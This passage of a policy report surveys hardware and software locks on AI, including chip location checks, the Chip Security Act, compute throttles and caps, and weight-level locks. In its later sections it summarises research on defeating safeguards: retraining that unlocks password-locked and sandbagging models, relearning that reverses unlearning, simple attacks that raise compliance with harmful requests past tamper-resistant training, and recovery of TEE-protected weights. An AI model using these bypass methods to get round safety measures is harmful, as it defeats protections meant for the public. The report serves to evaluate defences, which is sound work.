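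The cost looks manageable. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nobody has built the network yet, but for a million chips, the higher figure is $12.50 per chip a year. Companies would also have to pay for audits and investigations.

Location checks are a form of attestation and don't themselves restrict the chip. A chip that fails to reply keeps running at full speed, and any consequence depends on what people decide to do. A regulator could turn the check into a capability lock by refusing to renew the licence of any chip whose location it couldn't confirm.

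Dorsey reports that Nvidia offers customers an opt-in service for monitoring their chips' locations, and that demonstrations of the timing method have used Nvidia's H100s. The service may help a company keep track of its own equipment, but smugglers won't opt in.

Whether Nvidia could make the check compulsory was still in dispute in 2026. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, who supports them, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately they could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. The two claims could both be true, since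 Nvidia could write the software before anyone knew how reliably it would work across thousands of data centres.

### The Chip Security Act in Congress

The Action Fund defends the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but the cost estimate doesn't include a vote count.

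Its supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, proposed adding it to the defence bill. *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported in July that senators planned to include it in their version too. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip export bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

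A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, which matches the purpose of the Chip Security Act. They expected a House vote as early as that week. The official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still had a blank for its bill number, so the tracking requirements were not yet law.

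### What the Act would require

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version proposed in June, would make the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China. The Secretary could accept timing a chip's replies, periodic inspections, or regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, and the Secretary could waive the rules if they burdened American companies too much.

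| Deadline after the Act becomes law | Step | Date if it became law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports on which mechanisms to use | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes rules | 27 September 2027 |
| 1 year | Final rules; exported chips need a mechanism | End of 2027 |
| 2 years | First study of stronger mechanisms, repeated yearly for three years | End of 2028 |
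| Up to 2 years after that study | Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | End of 2030 |

The 2025 version was stricter. It would have required location checks within 180 days and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under the June text, the Secretary has a year and can decide whether to require such reports.

The option to use inspections could also weaken the rules. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or come at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. An owner who knew the date could bring missing chips back for the day, and the earlier calculation of inspectors' chances of finding tampered chips wouldn't apply. CBO also expects enforcement to need the equivalent of only ten full-time staff and to cost a total of $12 million through 2031.

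### The kill-switch disclaimer

Huizenga's text states that it does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The text also doesn't direct the Secretary to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

This wording means only that the Act doesn't order the Secretary to require a kill switch. It doesn't forbid one, though the Action Fund describes it as an explicit ban. The later studies must consider ways to prevent tampering and any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips. The Secretary could then require stronger mechanisms. An expiring licence is a way to prevent unauthorised use, so a future Secretary might argue that the Act permits one, and chipmakers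 would probably challenge that reading in court. CSIS writes that under the 2025 version the later study could have covered slowing chips down.

The studies would also have to estimate the cost of tampering with chips, disabling them or getting around their security mechanisms on a large scale. Petrie and Aarne couldn't give that figure for sealed enclosures. A government would need such an estimate to judge whether any stronger mechanism was worth giving someone the power to turn off other people's chips.

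## Whether less computing power means less capable AI

Being able to slow or stop other people's chips is useful only if AI with less computing power is less capable. Most proposals for hardware locks are based on this assumption. It is largely true for training a new model, but much less true for running an existing one.

### How slower chips affect training

The time it takes to train a model depends on four quantities:

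training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Speed per chip is the maximum speed in the chipmaker's specifications. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the chips reach in practice. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Marin, an open AI project that began at Stanford University, has published enough detail to estimate how much computation its training requires. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters that uses only 23 billion of them for each token. The project began training it in August. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (Huxiu, 2026) reports a plan to process 18.75 trillion tokens in about three months on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 accelerators each, or 792 in total. A common estimate of six operations per active parameter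 per token gives about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, compared with Huxiu's figure of 2.7 × 10^24.

Nvidia rates each of these accelerators at about 2.5 × 10^15 half-precision operations a second. To finish in 90 days, the run needs a utilisation of about 17.5%:

2.7 × 10^24 ÷ (792 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.175) ≈ 7.8 million seconds ≈ 90 days

A lock that slowed the whole run would leave the developer with a choice between waiting longer and finding more chips.

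| Speed of each chip | Time with 792 chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 90 days | 792 |
| One fifth | 450 days | 3,960 |
| 1% | About 25 years | 79,200 |

Bigger clusters usually lose some utilisation to communication, so the true chip counts would be somewhat higher.

A throttle that slowed only the arithmetic could have a much smaller effect. Suppose the chips spent 17.5% of the run calculating at their rated speed and the other 82.5% waiting for data. Cutting the arithmetic to a fifth of its speed would make the calculating take five times as long but leave the waiting unchanged, so the whole run would take 1.7 times as long rather than five times. The real slowdown would depend on why utilisation was low.

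### A finished model on a slow chip

A throttle doesn't change a model's weights, so a throttled chip gives the same answers more slowly. An answer that normally takes a minute takes five minutes at a fifth of full speed and 100 minutes at 1%. The delay hardly matters to somebody who wants one dangerous answer, such as how to make a toxin. Preventing the model from giving that answer would require another measure, such as removing the knowledge from the model.

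Speed matters much more in a cyberattack, as discussed earlier, and when running large numbers of AI agents. If a data centre that can run 10,000 agents at full speed is slowed to a fifth of that speed, it can do the work of only 2,000.

Ma and Forzani define capability as a combination of a model's output quality and speed, so by their definition every effective throttle reduces capability. They argue that a throttled user must either accept slower answers or switch to a weaker model, and that both reduce the risk. But their simulations measured only speed, so they provide no evidence about how many users would switch or how much ability those users would lose.

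A company whose customers won't wait for a slow chatbot might well switch to a smaller model, but an attacker without a deadline has little reason to do so. Users who need speed can also recover some of it in other ways. Storing the weights in four bits instead of 16, as owners of the unlocked mining cards did, cuts the data the chip must read for each token by three quarters, usually with a modest loss of quality. A model like Marin's, which uses about 4% of its parameters for each token, can also be much faster than its total size suggests.

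A throttle can reduce the quality of a model's answers when there is a deadline. Many models do better on hard problems if they write a long chain of reasoning, or produce several answers and pick the best. Ansari points out that these methods can greatly change the risk from a model without further training. At a fifth of the speed, a model that could have written 50,000 tokens of reasoning before a deadline could write only 10,000, though it could still write all 50,000 if there were no deadline.

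Limits on memory can force a switch to a smaller model more directly. The locked mining cards, for example, couldn't hold a large model, though an owner with enough cards could divide one among them.

### Caps on the links between chips

Another kind of lock leaves each chip at full speed but stops large numbers of them from working together. In the 2024 RAND report, Kulp and colleagues called their version the "Fixed Set". Chips in an authorised group can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside it.

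BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had already asked for public comments on a similar idea in October 2023. Its example was a product with up to 256 accelerators, with data transfer to or from anything outside the group capped at 1 GB a second in at least one direction. Each chip might prove its membership with a digital signature, using a private key in tamperproof hardware. BIS suggested exempting such products from some export controls, since buyers could train small and medium-sized models but would struggle to combine groups to train a very large one.

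A cap like this relies on training needing far more communication than inference. In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the groups combine their gradients, the numbers that say how to adjust each weight. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate that the gradients for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, take up about 1.34 terabytes. If a step normally takes ten seconds, sending that much data at 1 GB a second would add 22 minutes to it, making training more than 130 times slower. Groups that only answer users' questions don't need to exchange gradients. Even a busy group of 72 chips would need only about 1.4 MB a second for the text going in and out.

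Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the traffic between two connected computers with four A100s in total. Training two small language models sent 2 to 3 GB a second between the computers. Text generation sent about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. They concluded that a cap of 1 MB a second would allow all the inference they tested and make training impractically slow. That cap is a thousand times stricter than BIS's example. A four-chip test is also a poor guide to commercial data centres, where a single copy of a model may run across dozens of chips.

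A cap this strict would slow the loading of a model onto the chips. At one byte per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model would take almost eight days to load at 1 MB a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts of data, but low-communication training also sends its data that way. Capping only outgoing data, which BIS's wording would allow, seems safer. A model could then load at full speed, while groups would still have trouble sending each other updates.

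The cap could also miss some important kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, so much of the work is ordinary inference. Methods that train only a small add-on to the model have less data to send. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither kind of training. Their monitoring software also ran on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner could have falsified its readings.

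### Training that rarely communicates

The bigger problem for link caps is that developers are finding ways to train with much less communication. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it on two computers with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the computers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB, and the brief exchanges peaked at 0.15 to 0.20 GB a second.

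The alarm, set at 1 MB a second, easily caught these exchanges. If 1 MB a second had been a hard cap, sending 100 GB would have taken about 28 hours. Without a cap, the ordinary training run sent its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half. BIS's cap of 1 GB a second would not have slowed the DiLoCo run.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a more economical method to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Up to 20 groups contributed at a time, most of them with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Each round had four steps:

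1. Every group started with the same weights and trained its own copy for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes.
2. It calculated how much each weight had changed.
3. Out of every 4,096 changes, it sent only the 64 largest, rounded to two bits each. It saved what it hadn't sent and added most of it to the next round's changes.
4. Every group averaged the changes it received and updated its weights.

This reduced the data sent by a factor of more than 146 compared with sending every change in full. Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. This figure counts only time lost to exchanges, so it isn't the utilisation in the training-time formula. They say the groups needed no more than 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, similar to a good home connection.

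Those connection speeds don't fit the rest of the figures. Each change takes 14 bits, 12 of them for its position, so a group would send about 2 GB per round and download about 37 GB from the other 19 groups. At 500 megabits a second, the download would take ten minutes, and the chips would be training only about two-thirds of the time. The groups may have had faster connections than the stated limit. But downloading 37 GB in 70 seconds requires only about 0.5 GB a second, so BIS's cap wouldn't have slowed the run. A cap of 1 MB a second would have made the run about 30 times slower.

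Lidin and colleagues compare their model with the other main training runs done over the internet. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The operation counts use the same six-operation estimate as before.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
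| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Approximate operations | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| MMLU score | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% |

Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU but about four points lower on two tests of common sense. Meta trained Llama 2 in conventional data centres on nearly twice as many tokens, but that model dates from 2023. The method works at this size, but Marin's run is nearly six times as large as Covenant-72B's, and a run at the old US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would be about 200 times as large.

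In April 2026 Ansari still gave 10 billion parameters as the size of the largest model trained over the internet, although Covenant-72B had appeared the month before. The number of operations used in the largest internet training runs grew about eightfold between late 2024 and March 2026. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing used to train leading models doubles about every six months, which would be almost sixfold growth over the same period. On those figures, internet training is catching up with leading models only slowly.

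### Doing more with the same chips

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Hall reports a 2026 example from the Marin project, whose first large mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In theory, it should have trained 6.7 times as fast as under the project's earlier recipe, which used all of them. The actual speed-up on Google's TPU v4 chips was 3.6 times. In the training-time formula, the number of operations fell sharply, but utilisation apparently also fell, to about 54% of its previous level (3.6 ÷ 6.7).

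This isn't a yearly rate of progress for the whole field, because Marin was partly catching up with other developers who had used mixtures of experts for years. For a longer-term rate, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty range of about five to 14 months. Their data end in 2023, and progress could be faster now that AI helps with the research.

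Some savings in computing power depend on a stronger model that has already been trained. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to make a smaller model that stays below a legal limit on training. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it. A lock that prevented a company from training a large model would therefore do little to stop it from adapting one it could download.

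### What Chinese developers did with restricted chips

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known test of a hardware restriction. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it in 2024 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips in the same server at 400 GB a second instead of 900.

DeepSeek's technical report gives a total training time of about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower links by sending each token to at most four servers and using 20 of each chip's 132 compute units to move data. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster. The run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, based on 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which is slightly more than Marin's.

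DeepSeek-V3 was competitive with leading American models, so the restriction on the H800 didn't prevent strong results. But the H800's links were still 400 times as fast as BIS's proposed cap, and its arithmetic speed wasn't restricted. Its replacement, the H20, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. At the same utilisation, DeepSeek's run would take a little over a year on 2,048 H20s. It might take less time, because the H20's memory and links are fast relative to its arithmetic, which should raise utilisation.

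Ansari cites research that found that Chinese models matched leading American releases within months and that Chinese-made chips were approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Another study in Ansari's review describes China's chip manufacturing as "generations behind" in areas such as the most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. The performance of Chinese models is weak evidence of what restricted chips can do, because the models' developers may also have used smuggled chips, foreign data centres or chips bought before the rules changed.

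### How much time a cap buys

Computing power still matters despite these results. Developers with better methods still spend more on computing each year, because the same methods produce even better models on more chips. A company capped at a hundredth of its rival's computing power would probably stay behind, as long as the rival could use the same methods. Caps may also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers need chips for their experiments.

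A cap could also delay a particular ability even if it couldn't prevent it. Suppose a developer has to wait until better methods make up for the missing computing power:

delay = halving time × log₂(reduction in computing power)

The table uses the eight-month estimate from Ho and colleagues and the two ends of their range.

| Computing power available | Needs halve every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
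|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 12 months | 19 months | 33 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

A developer who is willing to run the chips for longer can reduce the delay. At a fifth of full speed, Marin's run would finish about 12 months late if it started immediately, or 19 months late if the team waited until the run would again take only 90 days. At 1% of full speed, a run started immediately would take 25 years, so the team would finish much sooner by waiting. Even a one-year delay could be valuable if governments or safety researchers used it to prepare, but the formula assumes that the lock holds the whole time.

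A fixed cap on computing becomes weaker every year. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then after three years a developer limited to 10^25 operations could match a model that would have needed about 2.3 × 10^26 at the start. Faster chips also weaken a limit on the number of chips in a group. A group of 256 accelerators of the kind Marin is using could complete Marin's run in about nine months at the same utilisation, without sending data outside the group. The same run would have taken almost two years on 256 H100s, which were current when BIS suggested 256 chips.

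*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators test models regularly and lower the limit when one reaches a given level of ability with less computing. The European Union's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, already lets the European Commission change that number. But researchers Ansari cites want to raise it to 10^26 because more and more models exceed it. Raising the limit would spare ordinary developers some paperwork but also exempt models whose abilities recently required far more computing.

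Lowering a limit built into chips would be harder than changing a number in a law. A regulator could issue smaller licences, but it couldn't change a limit wired into the silicon. Ansari also cites a warning that limits low enough to stop attacks using small AI models would disrupt many legitimate users in universities and businesses.

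## Locks inside a model's weights

A cap on computing power affects everything a chip does, yet some dangerous answers take very little computing. A lock in the model's weights could block one ability without affecting the rest of the model. Developers have tried encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved hardware, requiring a key to use an ability, and removing the ability altogether. The hardest test for each method is an attacker who has a copy of the weights and can retrain, or fine-tune, the model by continuing its training on new text.

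### Encrypted weights

Encrypted weights are useless without the decryption key. In principle, a chip can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but this can take up to 10,000 times the usual time and storage, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). At that rate, even a small image-recognition network can take minutes to process a picture.

Practical systems therefore decrypt the weights inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed-off area described earlier. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind presents this as a defence against attackers who have already broken into the servers. A developer could use attestation to decide which machines receive the decryption key.

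This protection slows the model down. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), the machine has to encrypt and authenticate every block of weights that crosses between the main processor and the accelerator, and this slows it most when it serves many requests together. On a phone, the sealed area holds only a few megabytes, so a system called TZ-LLM decrypts the model one layer at a time, as the phone needs it. A thief who copies the phone's memory therefore doesn't get the model.

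Some designs keep only a small secret in the sealed area and let an ordinary accelerator do the heavy arithmetic. In a simplified version, the owner shuffles the rows of each layer's weights W with a secret permutation P and gives out only the shuffled weights W′:

W′ = P × W

correct output = P⁻¹ × (W′ × input)

The accelerator multiplies by W′, and the sealed area puts the results back in order. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on systems that prepare their secret masking values in advance and reuse them. The reuse let an attacker recover the entire protected model and bypass the tampering checks. In a licence scheme, a nonce prevents this mistake.

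AdaLoc, a scheme in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), uses part of the model as the key. It keeps the original values of about 5% of a network's neurons in the sealed area and leaves a barely working model outside. Authorised users can adapt the model by retraining only those neurons. With older locks of this kind, retraining the model makes the key work less well. Nobody has yet scaled AdaLoc to large language models. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a lock closer to a commercial licence, which ties the weights to the security hardware of a single device so that a customer can't move them to another. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, describes this sort of encryption as promising for models that anyone can download, but still at an early stage.

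All these schemes fail once someone leaks the decrypted weights. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, which fits on a memory card. Anyone with that file can run the model on any suitable machine, and the developer can't revoke access. A leak doesn't require breaking a chip, because the developer's own staff may handle unencrypted weights during training. Google DeepMind notes that a sealed area could in principle protect training too, but that protecting a finished model is easier.

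Encryption also controls only where a model runs. On an approved machine, the model has all its abilities, including the dangerous ones.

### A password in the prompt

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced password-locked models as a tool for safety testing. These models hide certain abilities unless the prompt contains a secret string. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, but ordinary prompts may not bring out every ability a model has. Bringing out the rest is called elicitation. Because the researchers had hidden the abilities themselves, they could measure how well elicitation worked. Their results are also evidence about how strong this kind of lock can be, though they weren't trying to build a strong one.

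They made each model in three steps:

1. They trained a capable model to do a task well.
2. They trained a much weaker model to attempt the same task and collected its poor answers.
3. They trained the capable model to give good answers when the password appeared before and after the question, and to imitate the weak model's answers otherwise.

They then retrained the locked models without the password, using good answers from another source.

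| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model | Effect of retraining on good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one example restored most of the ability |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one example restored most of the ability |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Fast but incomplete recovery |
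| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred examples restored most of the ability |

Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because a one-letter answer teaches the model less than a page of working. In the mistake-explanation task, the researchers suspect the locked model couldn't imitate the example explanations well.

Retraining also worked less well with poor examples. When the researchers retrained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but stayed below their full ability, no matter how many examples the researchers used. A lock could therefore protect an ability if attackers can't supply examples as good as the model's best work.

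An attacker who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by having a locked model write 640 answers, retraining it on the best 64, and repeating this 50 times. The method restored most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes. It worked much less well on mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia 1B almost never solved a problem and so produced few correct answers for retraining.

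Using a different password for each subject didn't help much. Retraining on examples from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, although examples from a subject that wasn't locked had little effect. In a toy experiment with 18-million-parameter models, attackers needed two to four times as many examples when the lock was built in from the start of training, but retraining eventually unlocked all of those models too.

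An earlier study of small models, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), suggests why so few examples are enough. Fine-tuning changed the models' abilities very little and mostly changed which ones they used. A lock added by fine-tuning leaves the ability in place, so a little more fine-tuning can bring it back.

A longer password does not prevent this attack. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) explains that when the key is only text in the prompt, an attacker can train the model to behave as if the key were present. An encrypted file is different because decrypting it depends mathematically on the key. The paper proposes a compact key that changes the weights themselves, with different keys for different levels of access.

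Two other papers from 2026 brought out locked abilities without changing the weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* compared locks made by prompting, training on examples, reinforcement learning, and circuit breaking, which trains a model to change how it processes certain text. All four kinds of locked model kept their accuracy when the prompt contained the right text, and adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran often recovered that accuracy without the text.

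*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) used a similar method on eleven password-locked models and needed only about 40 pairs of examples. But one half of each pair came from running the model with its password, so someone without the password couldn't repeat the attack in that form. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the ability survives inside the model than that an outsider can reach it this way. The method reached its limit on a model that had circuit breaking added to the password lock.

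*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training. This gives safety testers a reason to be cautious about these results, but the experiments apply almost directly to the use of a password as a lock.

### Different keys for different users

A provider can prevent this kind of retraining by keeping the weights on its own servers, which makes keys in the prompt more useful. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models to answer medical questions only when the system prompt (the provider's hidden instructions to the model) contained a key of ten random tokens. In a second experiment, the key protected facts about invented authors. The lock reduced Llama 3 8B's ordinary performance only slightly, from 65.2% to 63.9% on MMLU.

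The medical lock made the right decision at least 99.7% of the time. The lock on the invented authors scored between 94.8% and 98.1%, but a model with no lock would have scored 90.9%. These scores fit a test with 4,000 questions the model should have answered and 400 it should have refused. If that was the test, the three models revealed about 5, 43 and 69 of the 400 protected answers.

Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys and report that the models refused every protected question. That is hard to reconcile with the answers the models apparently gave with no key. It is also weak evidence of security, because Llama 2's vocabulary allows about 10^45 keys of ten tokens and nobody would try to guess one. But everyone with privileged access shares the same fixed key, so if one user passed it on, anyone who could put it in the system prompt could unlock the model.

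In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) considered a company that pays to customise a model on somebody else's servers and then loses the login code. They trained models to answer a question only if it began with a greeting such as "Hey! SylphicMind!". Of the training examples, 90% had the greeting and a normal answer, and the other 10% had no greeting and a refusal.

Six open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini learned the rule, mostly with a small loss of accuracy, although Qwen2 7B fell from 82% to 75% on one set of exam questions. Without the greeting, most models gave almost no correct answers, but GPT-4o mini still passed 19% of the time in medical conversations.

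Words similar to the secret word could also unlock the model. When the secret word was "Vivid", the synonyms "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" each worked almost every time, and the unrelated word "Spark" worked for a third of the questions. The invented name "SylphicMind" was more secure, but "EtherealMind" still unlocked the model. Conventional password checks don't have this problem because they compare strings exactly, whereas a language model responds to meaning.

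Companies often need more than two levels of access. *Permit* (2026) notes that training a separate add-on for each role becomes expensive as the number of roles grows. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this training by steering the model's internal signals to suit each user's permissions. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) gives general, coding and mathematics users separate keys and scrambles the model's internal signals when the key is missing. Its designers assume that an attacker can send any prompt but can't reach a secret on the server, and they describe it as access control, not cryptographic secrecy. An attacker who obtained leaked weights could try to remove the lock by retraining the model.

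### Making a finished model forget

Unlearning is meant to delete knowledge that a model already has. In a common method called RMU, the developer retrains the model so that dangerous text produces random-looking internal signals, while other text produces roughly the same signals as before. If unlearning worked completely, the dangerous knowledge would no longer be in the model for anyone to unlock.

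A good test of unlearning is to split the supposedly forgotten facts into two groups, retrain the model on one group and ask it about the other. If the knowledge is gone, learning the first group shouldn't bring back the second. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which models tested this way recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading methods had supposedly removed. Retraining on harmless, unrelated text can also accidentally undo unlearning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical way to distinguish bringing out old knowledge from teaching something new, which could make results like these easier to compare.

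Newer methods make models forget more thoroughly, but the forgetting does not necessarily last. *BLADE* (2026) reports a score of 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and keeping other knowledge, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. Both methods scored lower after a single pass of retraining on the forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes changing the less prominent parts of a model's internal signals, since retraining reverses those changes more slowly. On a test of cybersecurity knowledge, models treated this way recovered markedly less than models treated with older methods.

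In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate an ideal example, a model that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of retraining still brought the knowledge back, because the imitation had changed the model's answers without erasing the knowledge behind them. When they trained a new model from random weights to imitate one that had been through unlearning, the new model gained the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. Training a new model takes a lot of computing power, so they also developed a compromise that partly randomises the old model's weights before the imitation training.

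### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a lock survive fine-tuning. One method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining while the developer trains the model, and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses dangerous requests after such an attack. Another, SEAM, arranges the weights so that retraining for a harmful purpose damages the model's general abilities.

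In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav got past both SEAM and TAR without any retraining. On three sets of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM originally complied with 0% to 2%, but two simple, well-known attacks raised that to between 73% and 96%. TAR did better on one set, where compliance rose from 5% to 28%, but on another it rose from 4% to 62%. On the third, the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack.

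These rates are somewhat generous to the attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants of the main attack and counted a request as a success if any of them worked, although ten well-chosen variants did 85% as well on average. Another AI model judged whether each response was harmful, which doesn't show that the instructions in the response would have worked. The weakness is still basic, because both methods taught the model to refuse and protected the refusal but left much of the dangerous knowledge in the weights. Kuo and colleagues' own defence reduced the success rates by 10% to 20%.

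Kuo and colleagues found that the protection also generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, left TAR out of their experiments because it takes a lot of computing and is difficult to get working. They cite earlier studies in which TAR made models less fluent and still resisted retraining poorly. They tested circuit breaking instead, which had little effect on general ability, but retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

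Results for different defences are hard to compare because researchers choose their own attacks and metrics. To make comparison easier, *TamperBench* (2026) applies the same nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous biology by filtering their training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the original text and some on filtered versions. The simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the total. A more careful version used a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models trained on filtered text did no worse on tests unrelated to biology.

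O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set, while random guessing would score 25%, so a model could beat chance without any knowledge of biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version.

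The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training withstood. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s. That is a long test by the field's standards, but the original training used about 1,800 times as much text, and an attacker willing to spend more could retrain the models for longer.

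O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about dangerous biology, hoping this would resist retraining better than ignorance. It didn't clearly help, and it often raised the model's scores, perhaps because the model still learned the subject's vocabulary from the false documents.

Filtering whole documents also misses dangerous sentences in harmless articles. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep related knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two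 medical exams and lost a little of its ability in biology. Developers could still train it to refuse medical questions, and it learned to do so better than the unfiltered model.

Document filtering looks weaker in their retraining tests than in O'Brien and colleagues' results. Restoring the 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The two studies used different filters, subjects and measures of recovery. A filter's strength probably depends heavily on how much relevant text it misses.

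### Knowledge in removable parts

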